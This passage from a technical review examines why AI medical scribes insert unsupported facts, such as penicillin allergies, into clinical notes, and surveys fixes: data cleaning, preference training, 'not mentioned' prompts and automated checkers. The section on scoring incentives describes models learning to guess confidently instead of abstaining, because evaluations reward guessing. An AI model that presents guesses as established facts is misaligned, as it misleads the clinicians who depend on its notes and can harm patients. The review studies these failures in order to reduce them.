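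Conversations in which the patient denies having allergies wouldn't change the table, because they contain an answer. But a neural network doesn't cleanly separate these conversations from ones in which allergies never come up. Training on denials might make it more cautious when allergies aren't mentioned, or might teach it to write "no known allergies" in those cases too.

Negative examples could also cause omissions. Suppose "not discussed" now appears in the training notes ten times as often as "penicillin". A patient's clear report of a penicillin allergy might favour the true entry by 1000:1, which outweighs the 10:1 against that entry. If the recording is poor and the evidence is only 10:1, the two entries become equally likely, and a model that samples its answers would omit half of those allergies. All of these figures are illustrative, and they assume that the model can recognise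 that a topic is missing from a long conversation, which is harder than finding a word that is there.

### Why general-purpose models guess

The best-known theories of hallucination come from work on general factual questions, and nobody appears to have tested them on medical notes. They matter for AI scribes because vendors probably build these tools on general-purpose models, whose tendency to guess may carry over.

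Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well will invent some facts even under ideal conditions. Calibration means that probabilities match how often things happen. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument by using a language model to test whether sentences are valid, accepting those to which the model gives more than a certain probability. They prove that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the error rate of that test. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

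For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training text gives a rough minimum for a newly trained model's error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared, and the model can only guess those.

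An unmentioned allergy is like a birthday in that no pattern in the conversation reveals it. Otherwise, the theorem fits the penicillin error poorly. It concerns facts that are too rare in the training text, so it doesn't cover an error caused by penicillin being too common. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, though Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models copy mistakes from their data. They also set aside cases where judging an answer requires context outside the prompt. A doctor's knowledge of the patient's record is such context.

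*Innovation* (2026) also points out that the theorem's original bound becomes vacuous when the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it. Kalai and Vempala need a further assumption about probabilities to avoid this. Kalai and colleagues also reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it isn't calibrated in their sense. A scribe can do much the same by writing "not discussed".

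*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof has little bearing on whether a model can detect that one topic never came up. The same paper cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers are right, which suggests that many could use those estimates to decide when to leave a field unanswered.

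Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing to the way developers score them. Most of the popular tests they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Suppose a test scored allergy fields this way, and 20% of patients had a penicillin allergy. Writing "penicillin" for everyone would average 0.2 points per note, while writing "not discussed" would score zero. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, and guessing would score better than "not discussed" only when the model was more than 75% sure. A correct guess would still be an invented fact, so a scoring rule for notes should arguably give it no credit.

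The incentive also affects which remedies developers adopt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested one on four leading models, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the remedy improved scores at every penalty they tried. It would do little for the penicillin error, however, because a model that writes "penicillin" 95% of the time will write it in both drafts about 90% of the time, and so will not abstain.

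Scoring can't be the main explanation for Li and colleagues' result, because they trained their model to imitate reference notes. Where a reference note said "Not taken", training rewarded the model for writing "Not taken". The scoring explanation fits the general-purpose models behind commercial scribes better, but even there the influence is indirect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations. Training on human preferences may add to the problem, because *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

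### When the patient did give an answer

A theory about what a model writes when nothing was said can't explain any false penicillin allergy entries for patients who had told the doctor they had no allergies. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed that mistakes like this happen because a common association can displace a rarer one when a prompt contains several conditions. For example, "machine learning" displaced "African" when the Qwen chatbot was asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, and it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

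Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured this effect by training models from scratch on pairs of artificial sentences that shared most of their words but had different correct endings. One sentence in each pair appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The models sometimes gave the common sentence's ending to the rarer one, and the rate of this error rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore added about as much error as going from 10:1 to 50:1.

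The odds formula predicts an S-shaped curve on the same scale. The middle of an S is nearly straight, so the two accounts are compatible over a limited range, but they differ on the cause. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to competition inside the model, which compresses similar facts together and blurs the rarer one.

The team also fine-tuned existing models with up to 13 billion parameters, the size of qCammel-13b, on tasks that included questions with negations. The law's predictions were off by 8% on average. This is the closest experimental parallel to a model that is given "no allergies" and writes "penicillin", but the facts were artificial and none of the tasks included medical notes.

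They also found that errors increased as the distinguishing words became a smaller part of the sentence, but this finding transfers less easily to clinical notes. Conversations in Li and colleagues' dataset average 954 words, so if the law applied literally, a one-word answer such as "latex" would be very easy to get wrong. Yet their model correctly recorded a latex allergy, probably because the question "Any allergies?" marks the answer that follows, whereas the artificial sentences were randomly chosen tokens with no such cue.

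Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, so scribes built on the largest models may be more prone to it. However, they could not examine the training data of leading commercial models and offered only individual examples of those models' errors. Size alone probably doesn't determine how often a model makes this kind of error. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer, similar to asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong and DeepSeek 36.4%, so a scribe's tendency to override what a patient has said may depend heavily on which model its vendor chose.

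## Experiments that clean or extend the training data

If a model invents facts because its reference notes contain invented facts, removing them and retraining the model should help. Several teams have tried this on medical text. Others have added new examples or trained models on pairs of better and worse notes. Most of these teams used hospital summaries or chest X-ray reports, which are available in large public collections, so only some of the results apply directly to notes drafted from conversations.

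### Correcting a hundred summaries by hand

Hegselmann and colleagues started with 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients going home. Two medical students compared each one with the section of the hospital notes that a model would be given. They marked 286 facts that the section contradicted or didn't support, nearly three per summary. The work took each student 30 hours, plus six hours to settle their disagreements. The team then removed or replaced the marked facts, so it had an original and a cleaned version of each summary.

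The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. Both copies then summarised 20 other hospital stays. The copy trained on the original summaries invented 2.60 facts per summary, close to the 2.86 in its training summaries, while the copy trained on the cleaned summaries invented 1.55.

The two copies also wrote summaries for a made-up patient with heart failure and pneumonia. The first told the patient to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1000 mg twice a day, which nothing in the notes supported. The second only advised seeing the family doctor about diabetes medication. Both wrongly told the patient to keep taking antibiotics at home.

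Cleaning the training data worked best on the errors that matter most to a doctor. Across the 20 summaries, unsupported medications fell from nine to one and unsupported conditions from 16 to seven, but contradictions rose from three to four. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because cleaning makes a model less likely to add facts but doesn't help it read the source correctly.

Both copies wrote a little under 100 words on average and left out between three and four key facts per summary, so the improvement didn't come from writing less. Medical jargon rose from 1.05 to 1.68 terms per summary, which is unwelcome in a text for patients, though Hegselmann and colleagues don't consider the change substantial.

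The test had only twenty cases, and the results varied widely between them. The standard deviations were 2.39 and 1.99 invented facts per summary, about as large as the averages. If the two sets of summaries are treated as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 2.5 fewer invented facts per summary to about 0.4 more. Since both sets cover the same stays, a case-by-case comparison would probably be more precise. The labels are also uncertain, because only 59% of the invented facts in the generated summaries were marked independently by both students.

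The researchers gave GPT-4 five example summaries in its prompt, without retraining it. Across 20 summaries, it invented 14 facts with the original examples (0.70 per summary), eight with cleaned examples (0.40) and nine with no examples (0.45). The researchers call the difference between original and cleaned examples marginal. Cleaned examples were barely better than none, and their main benefit may have been to avoid the harm done by the original ones. A vendor that pastes real notes into a prompt to show a model the house style could be making the model less accurate.

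Removing every marked fact from Llama 2's training summaries still left about 60% of its errors. Some of these may come from its earlier training on general text, and some from simple misreading.

### Earlier X-rays that the model never saw

Radiologists compare new scans with earlier ones, so chest X-ray reports often describe a finding as "unchanged" or "worse". A model trained on these reports may write that the heart is stable in size even if it receives only the new image. This error is similar to a scribe recording a penicillin allergy when nobody has mentioned allergies, but it is easier to count because every comparison made without an earlier image is invented.

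References to earlier exams are common in the training data. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched a public collection of about 227,000 reports for 18 words that suggest a comparison and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. The share that actually make a comparison is somewhat lower, since a phrase like "emphysematous changes" matches the search but describes the lungs as they are now.

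They edited 103 reports by hand and used them to train a small model that decides, word by word, what to delete. The model reduced the number of these keywords in the whole collection from 259,376 to 82,074. Having GPT-3 rewrite every sentence would have cost an estimated $92,000. The cheaper method damaged some reports. One now contains the sentence "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", which has no verb, and another lost the radiologist's suggestion that a finding might be an after-effect of radiotherapy.

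Ramesh and colleagues then retrained a system that assembles reports from existing ones, and its output matched expert-edited reports slightly better than before. They write that the retrained system also makes far fewer comparisons with nonexistent scans, but they published counts only for the training reports, not for the system's output.

Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*. Their model, RadTex, referred to an earlier examination in 43.0% of its reports. They deleted every training sentence containing "prior" or "compar" (which also matches "compared" and "comparison") and retrained the model from scratch. References to earlier examinations fell by 99.8%, while the model's clinical score, which measures whether its reports name the same diseases as the radiologist's, fell by 4.0%. Deleting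 whole sentences probably caused some of that loss, because many of them also described the patient's current condition.

The deletion nearly eliminated the phrases it targeted, but the 99.8% figure overstates the improvement because Quigley and colleagues used the same word search to clean the data and to count the errors. A model trained on reports without the word "prior" will rarely write it, but can make the same claim in other words. Ramesh and colleagues found "unchanged" in 28.5% of reports and "stable" in 19.0%, and the RadTex search includes neither word. According to the paper, the final version of RadTex was trained on the cleaned reports, yet its published examples include "Interstitial edema is again seen in the right lung".

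The cleaned reports are a kind of negative example, since each image comes without an earlier scan and its report doesn't mention one. They are good evidence that negative examples can work. But the X-ray task is easier than filling in an allergy field. RadTex never receives an earlier scan, so it can safely learn never to mention one, but a scribe still has to write "penicillin" when a patient reports that allergy.

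### Common diseases and correct guesses

Quigley and colleagues also studied invented diseases. For each disease, they calculated precision, the share of the model's positive findings that agreed with the radiologist. Precision was higher for diseases that appeared more often in the training reports, with a correlation of 0.89 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Two older systems showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.62. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 38% of training reports, and 54% of RadTex's reports of it were correct. Fractures appeared in 2.6% of training reports, and 8.5% of RadTex's reports of them were correct. The researchers suggest that training on a more even mix of diseases could reduce invented findings.

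Part of this pattern arises because more patients have fluid around their lungs than have fractures. When each X-ray was paired with a randomly chosen training report as a comparison, the reports were right about fluid 35% of the time and about fractures 2% of the time. RadTex did about one and a half times as well as chance on fluid and more than four times as well on fractures, so its low precision for fractures doesn't show that it learned less about them.

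Collapsed lung appeared in 23.6% of the training reports, but randomly chosen reports that listed it were right only 2.2% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the training figure includes the many reports that mention a collapsed lung only to rule it out. If so, the frequencies for some diseases combine reports that confirm the disease with reports that rule it out, so they don't measure how often the model saw the disease reported as present.

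In the penicillin experiment, Li and colleagues' model may have learned from data in which penicillin was far more common than among the test patients. RadTex's training and test reports come from the same collection, so each disease should be about as common in one as in the other. Evening out how often each disease appears in the training reports would create a mismatch. If fractures became as common as fluid in those reports, the model might well start inventing fractures.

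### When cleaned reports did not help

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) got a much less encouraging result from cleaning in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*. They started with a model that had already learned to write X-ray reports and to invent comparisons with earlier exams. They chose about 20,000 training reports containing the string "compar" and had GPT-4 edit them line by line. For example, it changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present" and deleted lines such as "No change from prior image".

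They used the edited reports for ordinary fine-tuning and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs. In each pair, the cleaned report was preferred to the original. The researchers tried three versions of DPO, which differ in how much weight they give to the lines that GPT-4 had left unchanged.

| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier scan | Reports with at least one such line | Reports with a major error (33 cases, expert review) |
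|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.34 | 52% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned reports | 1.28 | 56% | 61% |
| Pairs, all lines weighted equally | 0.42 | 27% | 64% |
| Pairs, edited lines given double weight | 0.28 | 21% | 85% |
| Pairs, edited lines only | 0.39 | 25% | 70% |

Fine-tuning on the cleaned reports made no significant difference, while every version with preference pairs cut the invented comparisons by more than two-thirds. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem and that the preference method is necessary.

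The researchers' own counts suggest another explanation. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references to earlier scans. The 19,806 training reports contained 58,512 lines with such a reference before editing and 23,169 afterwards, a drop from 2.95 to 1.17 per report. The original model already produced only 1.34 per report, and the fine-tuned model produced 1.28, close to the frequency in the edited data. Because the researchers had picked reports with unusually many comparisons, GPT-4's editing only brought them down to about the level the model had already reached, and fine-tuning had almost nothing to correct.

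The experiment shows that partly cleaned reports didn't help, but it doesn't show what fully cleaned ones would do. RadTex suggests they would help a good deal, though that model was trained from scratch and had no earlier training to override. The keyword search behind these counts also slightly overcounts references. Radiologists who read 165 of the generated reports counted 0.63 per report, where the search counted 0.76. This affects the training and output figures alike, so the comparison still holds.

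### Why pairs can work with flawed data

The preference pairs came from the same imperfect editing, yet they worked. The reason lies in what DPO rewards. For each pair, it calculates a margin:

margin = log(new ÷ old probability of the better text) − log(new ÷ old probability of the worse text).

"Old" refers to the model before this training, and "new" to the model as it changes during training. The margin starts at zero. If training doubles the probability of the better text and halves that of the worse one, the margin becomes log 4, or about 1.4. Training adjusts the model to increase the margin, but the adjustments have less effect as the margin grows.

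A line that appears in both texts, including any comparison that GPT-4 missed, changes both terms by nearly the same amount, so it mostly cancels out. That leaves the differences between the texts, which are nearly always comparisons that GPT-4 removed. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't contrast two texts, so it raises the probability of everything in the cleaned report, including the comparisons still in it. The results in the table fit this account, since ignoring the unchanged lines gave almost the same result as weighting all lines equally.

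With double weight on the edited lines, the model made the fewest invented comparisons, but experts found a clinically significant error in 85% of its reports (28 of 33), up from 64% (21 of 33). That gap could be partly chance, but one of the two automatic measures of clinical accuracy also fell significantly on the full test set. Ordinary fine-tuning scored best on both automatic measures, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have chosen a model that still mentioned nonexistent scans in more than half its reports.

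### Preference pairs on newer models

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) also used the discharge summaries, apparently with the same 20 test cases as Hegselmann's team. Their main model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Clinicians counted the errors in each summary without knowing which model had written it.

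| Errors in the test summaries | Prompt only | Fine-tuned on doctors' summaries | Trained on preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Contradiction of the source | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Other | 10 | 16 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 57 | 15 |

Fine-tuning on uncorrected summaries nearly doubled the errors, and almost all of the increase was in unsupported facts. It also raised the clinicians' fluency rating from 4.05 to 4.53 out of 5. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own past notes could easily see both effects, and the more fluent prose would make the invented facts harder to spot.

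The preference pairs needed no human labeling. A program called MedCAT found medical terms in the model's draft that were missing from the source, and the model then revised the draft. Each pair used the revision as the preferred version and the draft as the rejected one. Without any retraining, running the same check and revision on each new summary left 25 errors with MedCAT and 22 with a different detector. Asking the model to revise without a detector left 31.

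This worked surprisingly well given that MedCAT is a poor detector. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested it on generated summaries, only 3.4% of the passages it flagged matched an invented fact, and it found a fifth of the invented facts. The pairs may have helped because they consistently discourage medical terms that the source doesn't contain, even when a particular flag is wrong. That would also explain why contradictions stayed at eight, since a contradiction often uses the source's own words.

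The same method might therefore stop a scribe from writing "penicillin" when nobody has mentioned it. It would probably help less when a patient says "I'm not allergic to penicillin", because the word is then in the transcript.

Preference training can also make a model too cautious, so that it leaves out true facts. Seethakantha and colleagues found no sign of this. The relevance rating, which depends on how many key facts a summary covers, rose from 3.23 to 3.90. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025), a study of nursing notes for heart failure patients in intensive care, also describes improvement in both invented and omitted facts. Before preference training, a Mistral model added conditions and procedures that weren't in the original note and left out clinical measurements. The paper supports this with a representative example, which can't show how often either error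 occurred.

The gains depend on the model. Training on preference pairs cut a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's errors from 26 to 13, but cut those of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 only from 15 to 13. A single clinician counted the errors for these two models. When the models were given only a prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 made 36 errors, more than any of the small models.

GPT-4 made only nine errors in the earlier study, but that isn't enough to conclude that GPT-5 is worse, because different clinicians counted the errors and a longer summary has more room for them. Comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between the two. GPT-5's result still suggests that a leading model from 2025 could add unsupported facts to a medical summary. GPT-5 has since been overtaken, and these figures don't show how its successors would perform.

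### Negative examples and corrupted notes

Negative examples and deliberately corrupted notes serve opposite purposes. A negative example contains a correct note for the model to imitate. For the man with the sore throat, the allergy field would read "not discussed". To make a corrupted note, a researcher changes that entry to "penicillin". Fine-tuning on the corrupted note would teach the model to invent allergies, so the note is useful only as the worse option in a preference pair with the correct note.

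In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) built pairs of this kind from discharge summaries. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 damage doctors' summaries, then trained Llama 2 and the much older GPT-2 to prefer the originals. With GPT-4's edits and the better of two training methods, Llama 2's factuality score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 6.48 to 6.82. Two medical students compared 50 of its summaries with those of an ordinarily fine-tuned Llama 2 and preferred the new ones 74% of the time. With DPO, the other method, they preferred 30 of the 50 new summaries (60%), a result that could easily happen by chance.

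These scores don't measure how many invented facts disappeared. The researchers' instructions for damaging a summary included omitting important information and adding details that weren't needed for diagnosis or treatment. Those details came from the source, so they weren't invented. One doctor and two medical students examined the edits for ten summaries and judged that about 72% of GPT-4's omissions did the intended damage, compared with 35% of its additions. The models may therefore have learned more from the pairs about keeping important facts than about avoiding invented ones.

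Using a doctor's summary as the preferred version in a pair has another risk, which is that the summary may itself contain unsupported facts. Hegselmann's team found nearly three per summary at the same hospital. If GPT-4 damages a summary by deleting one of those facts, the pair will train the model to prefer the version that keeps it. Checking the doctor's summary first would avoid this, but would require the manual work that synthetic pairs are meant to save.

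Mishra and colleagues also tried the reverse, asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to improve drafts from a smaller model. Human judges preferred the revised version in only 27% to 33% of cases. Llama 2 did significantly worse after training on these pairs of drafts and revisions than after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the corrections were too simple to teach a larger model much. Developers can't assume that a language model's revision is better than the original draft.

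### Writing conversations to fit existing notes

Real notes are much easier to obtain than recorded consultations, so some teams start from a note and have a language model write the conversation. Schlegel, Li and colleagues did this for a competition in turning doctor-patient dialogues into notes (*PULSAR at MEDIQA-Sum 2023*, 2023). They gave GPT-3.5 a note and asked for a plausible conversation. For full-length consultations, they then asked a second time for "um" and "hmm", because the model had left them out when first instructed to add them.

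The synthetic data helped only slightly. In the part of the competition that covered single sections of a note, the team had 1,201 real training examples, and adding 735 synthetic ones lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's word-overlap score from 41.9 to 41.4. For full consultations, the team had only 67 real examples, and synthetic data raised the score from 27.6 to 29.4. The best competing entry scored almost 20 points higher. Using a larger model helped more than extra data or extra medical training.

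Word overlap is a poor guide to invented facts. Schlegel and colleagues note that short reference texts such as "No known allergies." may have inflated their scores. A model that wrote this phrase for every conversation about allergies could match many of the references perfectly and still miss every real allergy. Their subjective impression was that synthetic data reduced invented content, but they did not count it. The evidence that synthetic conversations reduce invented facts is therefore much weaker than the evidence for cleaning or preference pairs, where people counted unsupported statements.

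In principle, the approach should still help with one cause of the problem. If the conversation covers everything in the note, the note has no outside facts for the model to imitate. In *MedSynth* (2025), one language model writes the dialogue, then a second adds some small talk and checks that the dialogue includes all the information in the note. This method adds missing facts to the dialogue, whereas Hegselmann's students removed unsupported facts from the summaries. It is also far cheaper, though the language model will miss some facts when checking.

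Generating conversations from real notes does little for topics that never come up. If a note says "no known allergies", the generated conversation will include a question about allergies and a denial. The training data then contains many allergy entries with a clear source and few conversations that never mention allergies, so a researcher would still have to add these negative examples. Starting from real notes does at least give the training data realistic frequencies, which the invented patients in Li and colleagues' dataset probably didn't have.

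### Notes as another clinician would have written them

Feder, Wald and colleagues from Johns Hopkins and Columbia presented a more elaborate form of augmentation at NeurIPS 2023. Their paper, *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, covers programs that read medical notes, for example to identify a patient's condition. Hospitals often send patients with a certain condition to the same few clinicians. A program can then learn to recognise the clinician's writing style instead of the illness, and it will do badly at another hospital where other people write the notes.

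Their remedy is to add versions of each note as other clinicians might have written it, keeping the patient's condition the same. Yoav Wald described the question they asked a language model in HealthITAnalytics' *Data Augmentation May Improve LLM Generalization on Clinical Notes*: "How would this note look had Dr. Beth written it?" If the training data contains every patient in several styles, style no longer predicts the illness. Replacing penicillin with randomly chosen allergies similarly weakens a pattern in the training data that won't hold for other patients.

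The main clinical results use a numerical version of this idea. The program represents each note as a list of numbers. To estimate how Dr Beth would have written a patient's discharge summary, the researchers find a similar patient whose summary she did write, and calculate

estimated summary = this patient's earlier note + (the similar patient's summary − the similar patient's earlier note).

The part in brackets is the change from the earlier note to Dr Beth's discharge summary. The method assumes that the same change would apply to both patients, which is reasonable only if their illnesses and treatment are alike. The researchers therefore matched patients by medications and laboratory results.

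The augmentation method raised the precision of a program for identifying conditions by more than 7 percentage points on notes from outside the hospital that supplied its training data. Recall, the share of true conditions that the program found, rose by more than 8 points. The method didn't help on notes from the original hospital. Simply asking a language model for more examples helped slightly on the original hospital's notes, but on outside notes it helped less than any of the more careful methods did. A scribe vendor that tests augmented data only on notes like its training notes could therefore choose the wrong method.

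None of these programs writes notes, so the results don't show that the technique would reduce invented facts in a scribe's drafts. The paper does describe how augmentation could add them. Suppose one clinician mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, while another rarely does. A language model that rewrites the second clinician's note in the first one's style may add a blood pressure reading that nobody took, which would put an invented fact into the training data. Feder and colleagues recommend giving the model the patient's actual measurements to use instead.

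## Experiments with prompts, automatic checkers and fixed fields

A developer who builds a scribe on another company's model may not be able to retrain that model, and a hospital that buys the finished product certainly can't. The developer can still rewrite the prompt, have a second model check each draft against the transcript, or copy some fields from the patient's record instead of having the language model write them. Researchers have measured the checkers in some detail, but they have hardly tested the simplest remedy, an instruction to write "not mentioned", on its own.

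### Instructions to write "not mentioned"

Asgari and colleagues, who worked for the scribe company Tortus, had GPT-4 draft notes from 25 mock consultations, first with one prompt and then with a revised one. Doctors found four major hallucinations with the first prompt and one with the second, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. An error counted as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers attribute part of the improvement to letting the model write "unknown" when information was missing.

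Both prompts already instructed the model to return "[NOT MENTIONED]" if the transcript had nothing to report, so comparing them can't show that instruction's effect. The new "unknown" option applied only to the status of each entry in the problem list. The revision also changed the template and required more detail and important denials. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be due to chance, though the fall in omissions is less likely to be.

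The revised prompt also includes two conflicting instructions, one to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" when there is no information and another to omit any section without information. A model can follow either one, so a doctor who finds no allergy entry won't know which it followed.

In another series, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a form with compulsory fields, again allowing "[NOT MENTIONED]" as an entry. The first version produced 61 major omissions and four hallucinations in 25 notes. After the researchers added rules on style and headings, there were no major omissions and three hallucinations. Compulsory fields evidently don't have to lead to many invented facts if the model can mark information as missing. However, every version allowed "[NOT MENTIONED]", so it is unclear how many facts GPT-4 would have invented without it.

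In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, a newer model, write notes from 250 synthetic dialogues. Another language model scored the notes at 98.5% for completeness, partly because they explicitly marked information that the transcript lacked. This scoring gives credit for admitting a gap, unlike the tests that give no credit for "I don't know". The score doesn't show that marking gaps led GPT-4.1 to invent fewer facts.

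Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the instruction on a current model, though one would cost little to run. A researcher could delete the exchange about allergies from 100 transcripts, draft each note with and without the instruction, and count the allergies that appear in the notes.

A developer could also have the scribe send the doctor a question. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) includes a prompt that makes a model generate the one question that would most improve the draft. The prompt bars the model from introducing a drug name that appears in neither the transcript nor the draft, so the question could be whether the patient has any allergies but couldn't mention penicillin. The doctor's answer would give the entry a real source, but the question would interrupt the doctor. The question might never appear in the sore-throat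 consultation, because the prompt also tells the model to generate none if the draft already covers the transcript.

### Self-critique and worked examples

Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, tested whether small open models could correct their own mistakes. The models answered 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries, a task that is easier to score than writing a note. After each answer, the model looked for the most serious error in it. If it reported one, the software found a worked example from a similar case and the model tried again. The model then compared the two answers and kept the first if the second looked worse.

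The share of correct answers, adjusted for mistakes by the GPT-4o judge, rose from 76.9% to 85.9% for a DeepSeek model, from 92.1% to 94.1% for Llama 3.1 and from 91.6% to 92.8% for Qwen2.5. The gains for BioMistral and Qwen3 could be due to chance. The whole process took about three times as long as generating a single answer.

The paper's unadjusted figures are less encouraging. DeepSeek gains five points instead of nine, and BioMistral falls from 53.8% to 50.8%, although its adjusted score rises from 48.1% to 50.4%. A lower unadjusted score always gives a lower adjusted one, so the two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the method.

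Examples without self-critique either had almost no effect or lowered scores. When the prompt included a wrong answer and its correction, Llama 3.1 scored 89.0% instead of 89.1%, Qwen2.5 fell from 88.7% to 86.9% and BioMistral fell from 53.8% to 49.7%. This agrees with the earlier finding that cleaned examples barely helped GPT-4. Examples can also introduce invented facts. In *SpecialtyScribe*, Goyal, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) found that two Anthropic models copied material from the prompt's examples into their output. A penicillin allergy mentioned in an example could therefore appear in the note of a patient who doesn't have one.

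Self-critique probably wouldn't prevent many errors about allergies the transcript doesn't mention. When Seethakantha and colleagues had a model revise its summaries without a detector, the errors didn't fall. GPT-4o found factual errors in 98% of the 348 wrong answers that Liao and colleagues collected from BioMistral, but it found fabricated sources in only 5%. The questions behind those answers generally had an answer somewhere in the summary, whereas the penicillin error arises when the transcript contains no answer.

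### The Leave-N-out test

A separate checker at least doesn't depend on the model detecting its own mistakes. Measuring how well such checkers work requires notes with a known number of unsupported facts. In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues at Amazon (2025) produced such notes by editing the transcripts and leaving the notes unchanged.

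The data came from ACI-Bench, a public collection of doctor-patient conversations with matching notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each note into small facts ("35-year-old male with hypertension" contains three) and chose N that didn't overlap. A language model then rewrote the transcript to remove every trace of those facts while keeping the conversation natural. If a note lists a penicillin allergy that the patient mentions twice, removing both mentions from the transcript leaves the unchanged note with an allergy that nobody reported.

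Medical scribes then checked all 570 edited transcripts. They corrected 428 lines, or about three lines for every four transcripts, so the automatic deletions needed little correction.

BN and colleagues also collected errors that arose naturally. Four language models wrote notes with simple, medium and complex prompts, and scribes labelled each statement. Each note's error count included hallucinations, misunderstandings and inferences. This set would therefore understate the accuracy of a checker that accepts reasonable inferences, as *Beyond Literal Summarization* recommends.

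The researchers measured how closely each checker's score followed the number of unsupported facts. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Checker | Deleted facts | Natural errors | Natural errors, excluding age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| FENICE, the best existing metric on deleted facts | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| One prompt that asks for a count of unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
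| One prompt that asks for a list of them | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Facts from the note, checked by a language model against the whole transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Facts from both texts, compared by a language model | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Facts from both texts, compared by a similarity score (BioBERT) | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

FENICE was the most sensitive to deleted facts but nearly useless on natural errors, so a vendor that tested it only on edited transcripts would have greatly overestimated it. Extracting facts from both texts and comparing the two lists worked much better on natural errors, though with a correlation of 0.36, the checker's score accounts for only about 13% of the variation in errors between notes.

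The true performance may be somewhat better, because the original notes contained errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion to their audit of three products, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 45 ACI-Bench notes and found that every one differed materially from its transcript, in 7.1 places on average. Many of the discrepancies were probably missing facts, but some were outright errors. Leave-N-out counts an unedited pair as having no unsupported facts, so it would penalize a checker that correctly found some.

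The study measures how well checkers detect unsupported facts, but not how often a model invents them after a deletion, because it kept the original notes instead of having a model write new ones from the edited transcripts. The 570 edited transcripts would be well suited to testing that. They would also make good negative examples for retraining, but only if someone first corrected the notes to match.

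### Why checkers miss omissions

A checker that looks only for unsupported statements would pass a blank note, so it matters whether a checker can find omissions too.

Fox and colleagues tested automatic checkers on 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single planted error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. A language model read each note with the transcript and scored it. Across eight versions of the checker, the faulty note scored worse than the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, counting ties as half. For removed facts, the figure was 50% to 63%, compared with 50% by chance.

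This is fairly encouraging for catching an invented allergy, although a clinic never has a correct version of the same note for comparison. On 300 medical texts in which doctors had labelled the errors, the best of the eight versions caught 51% of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. It had no transcript to check the texts against, so it should do better in an AI scribe, which has one.

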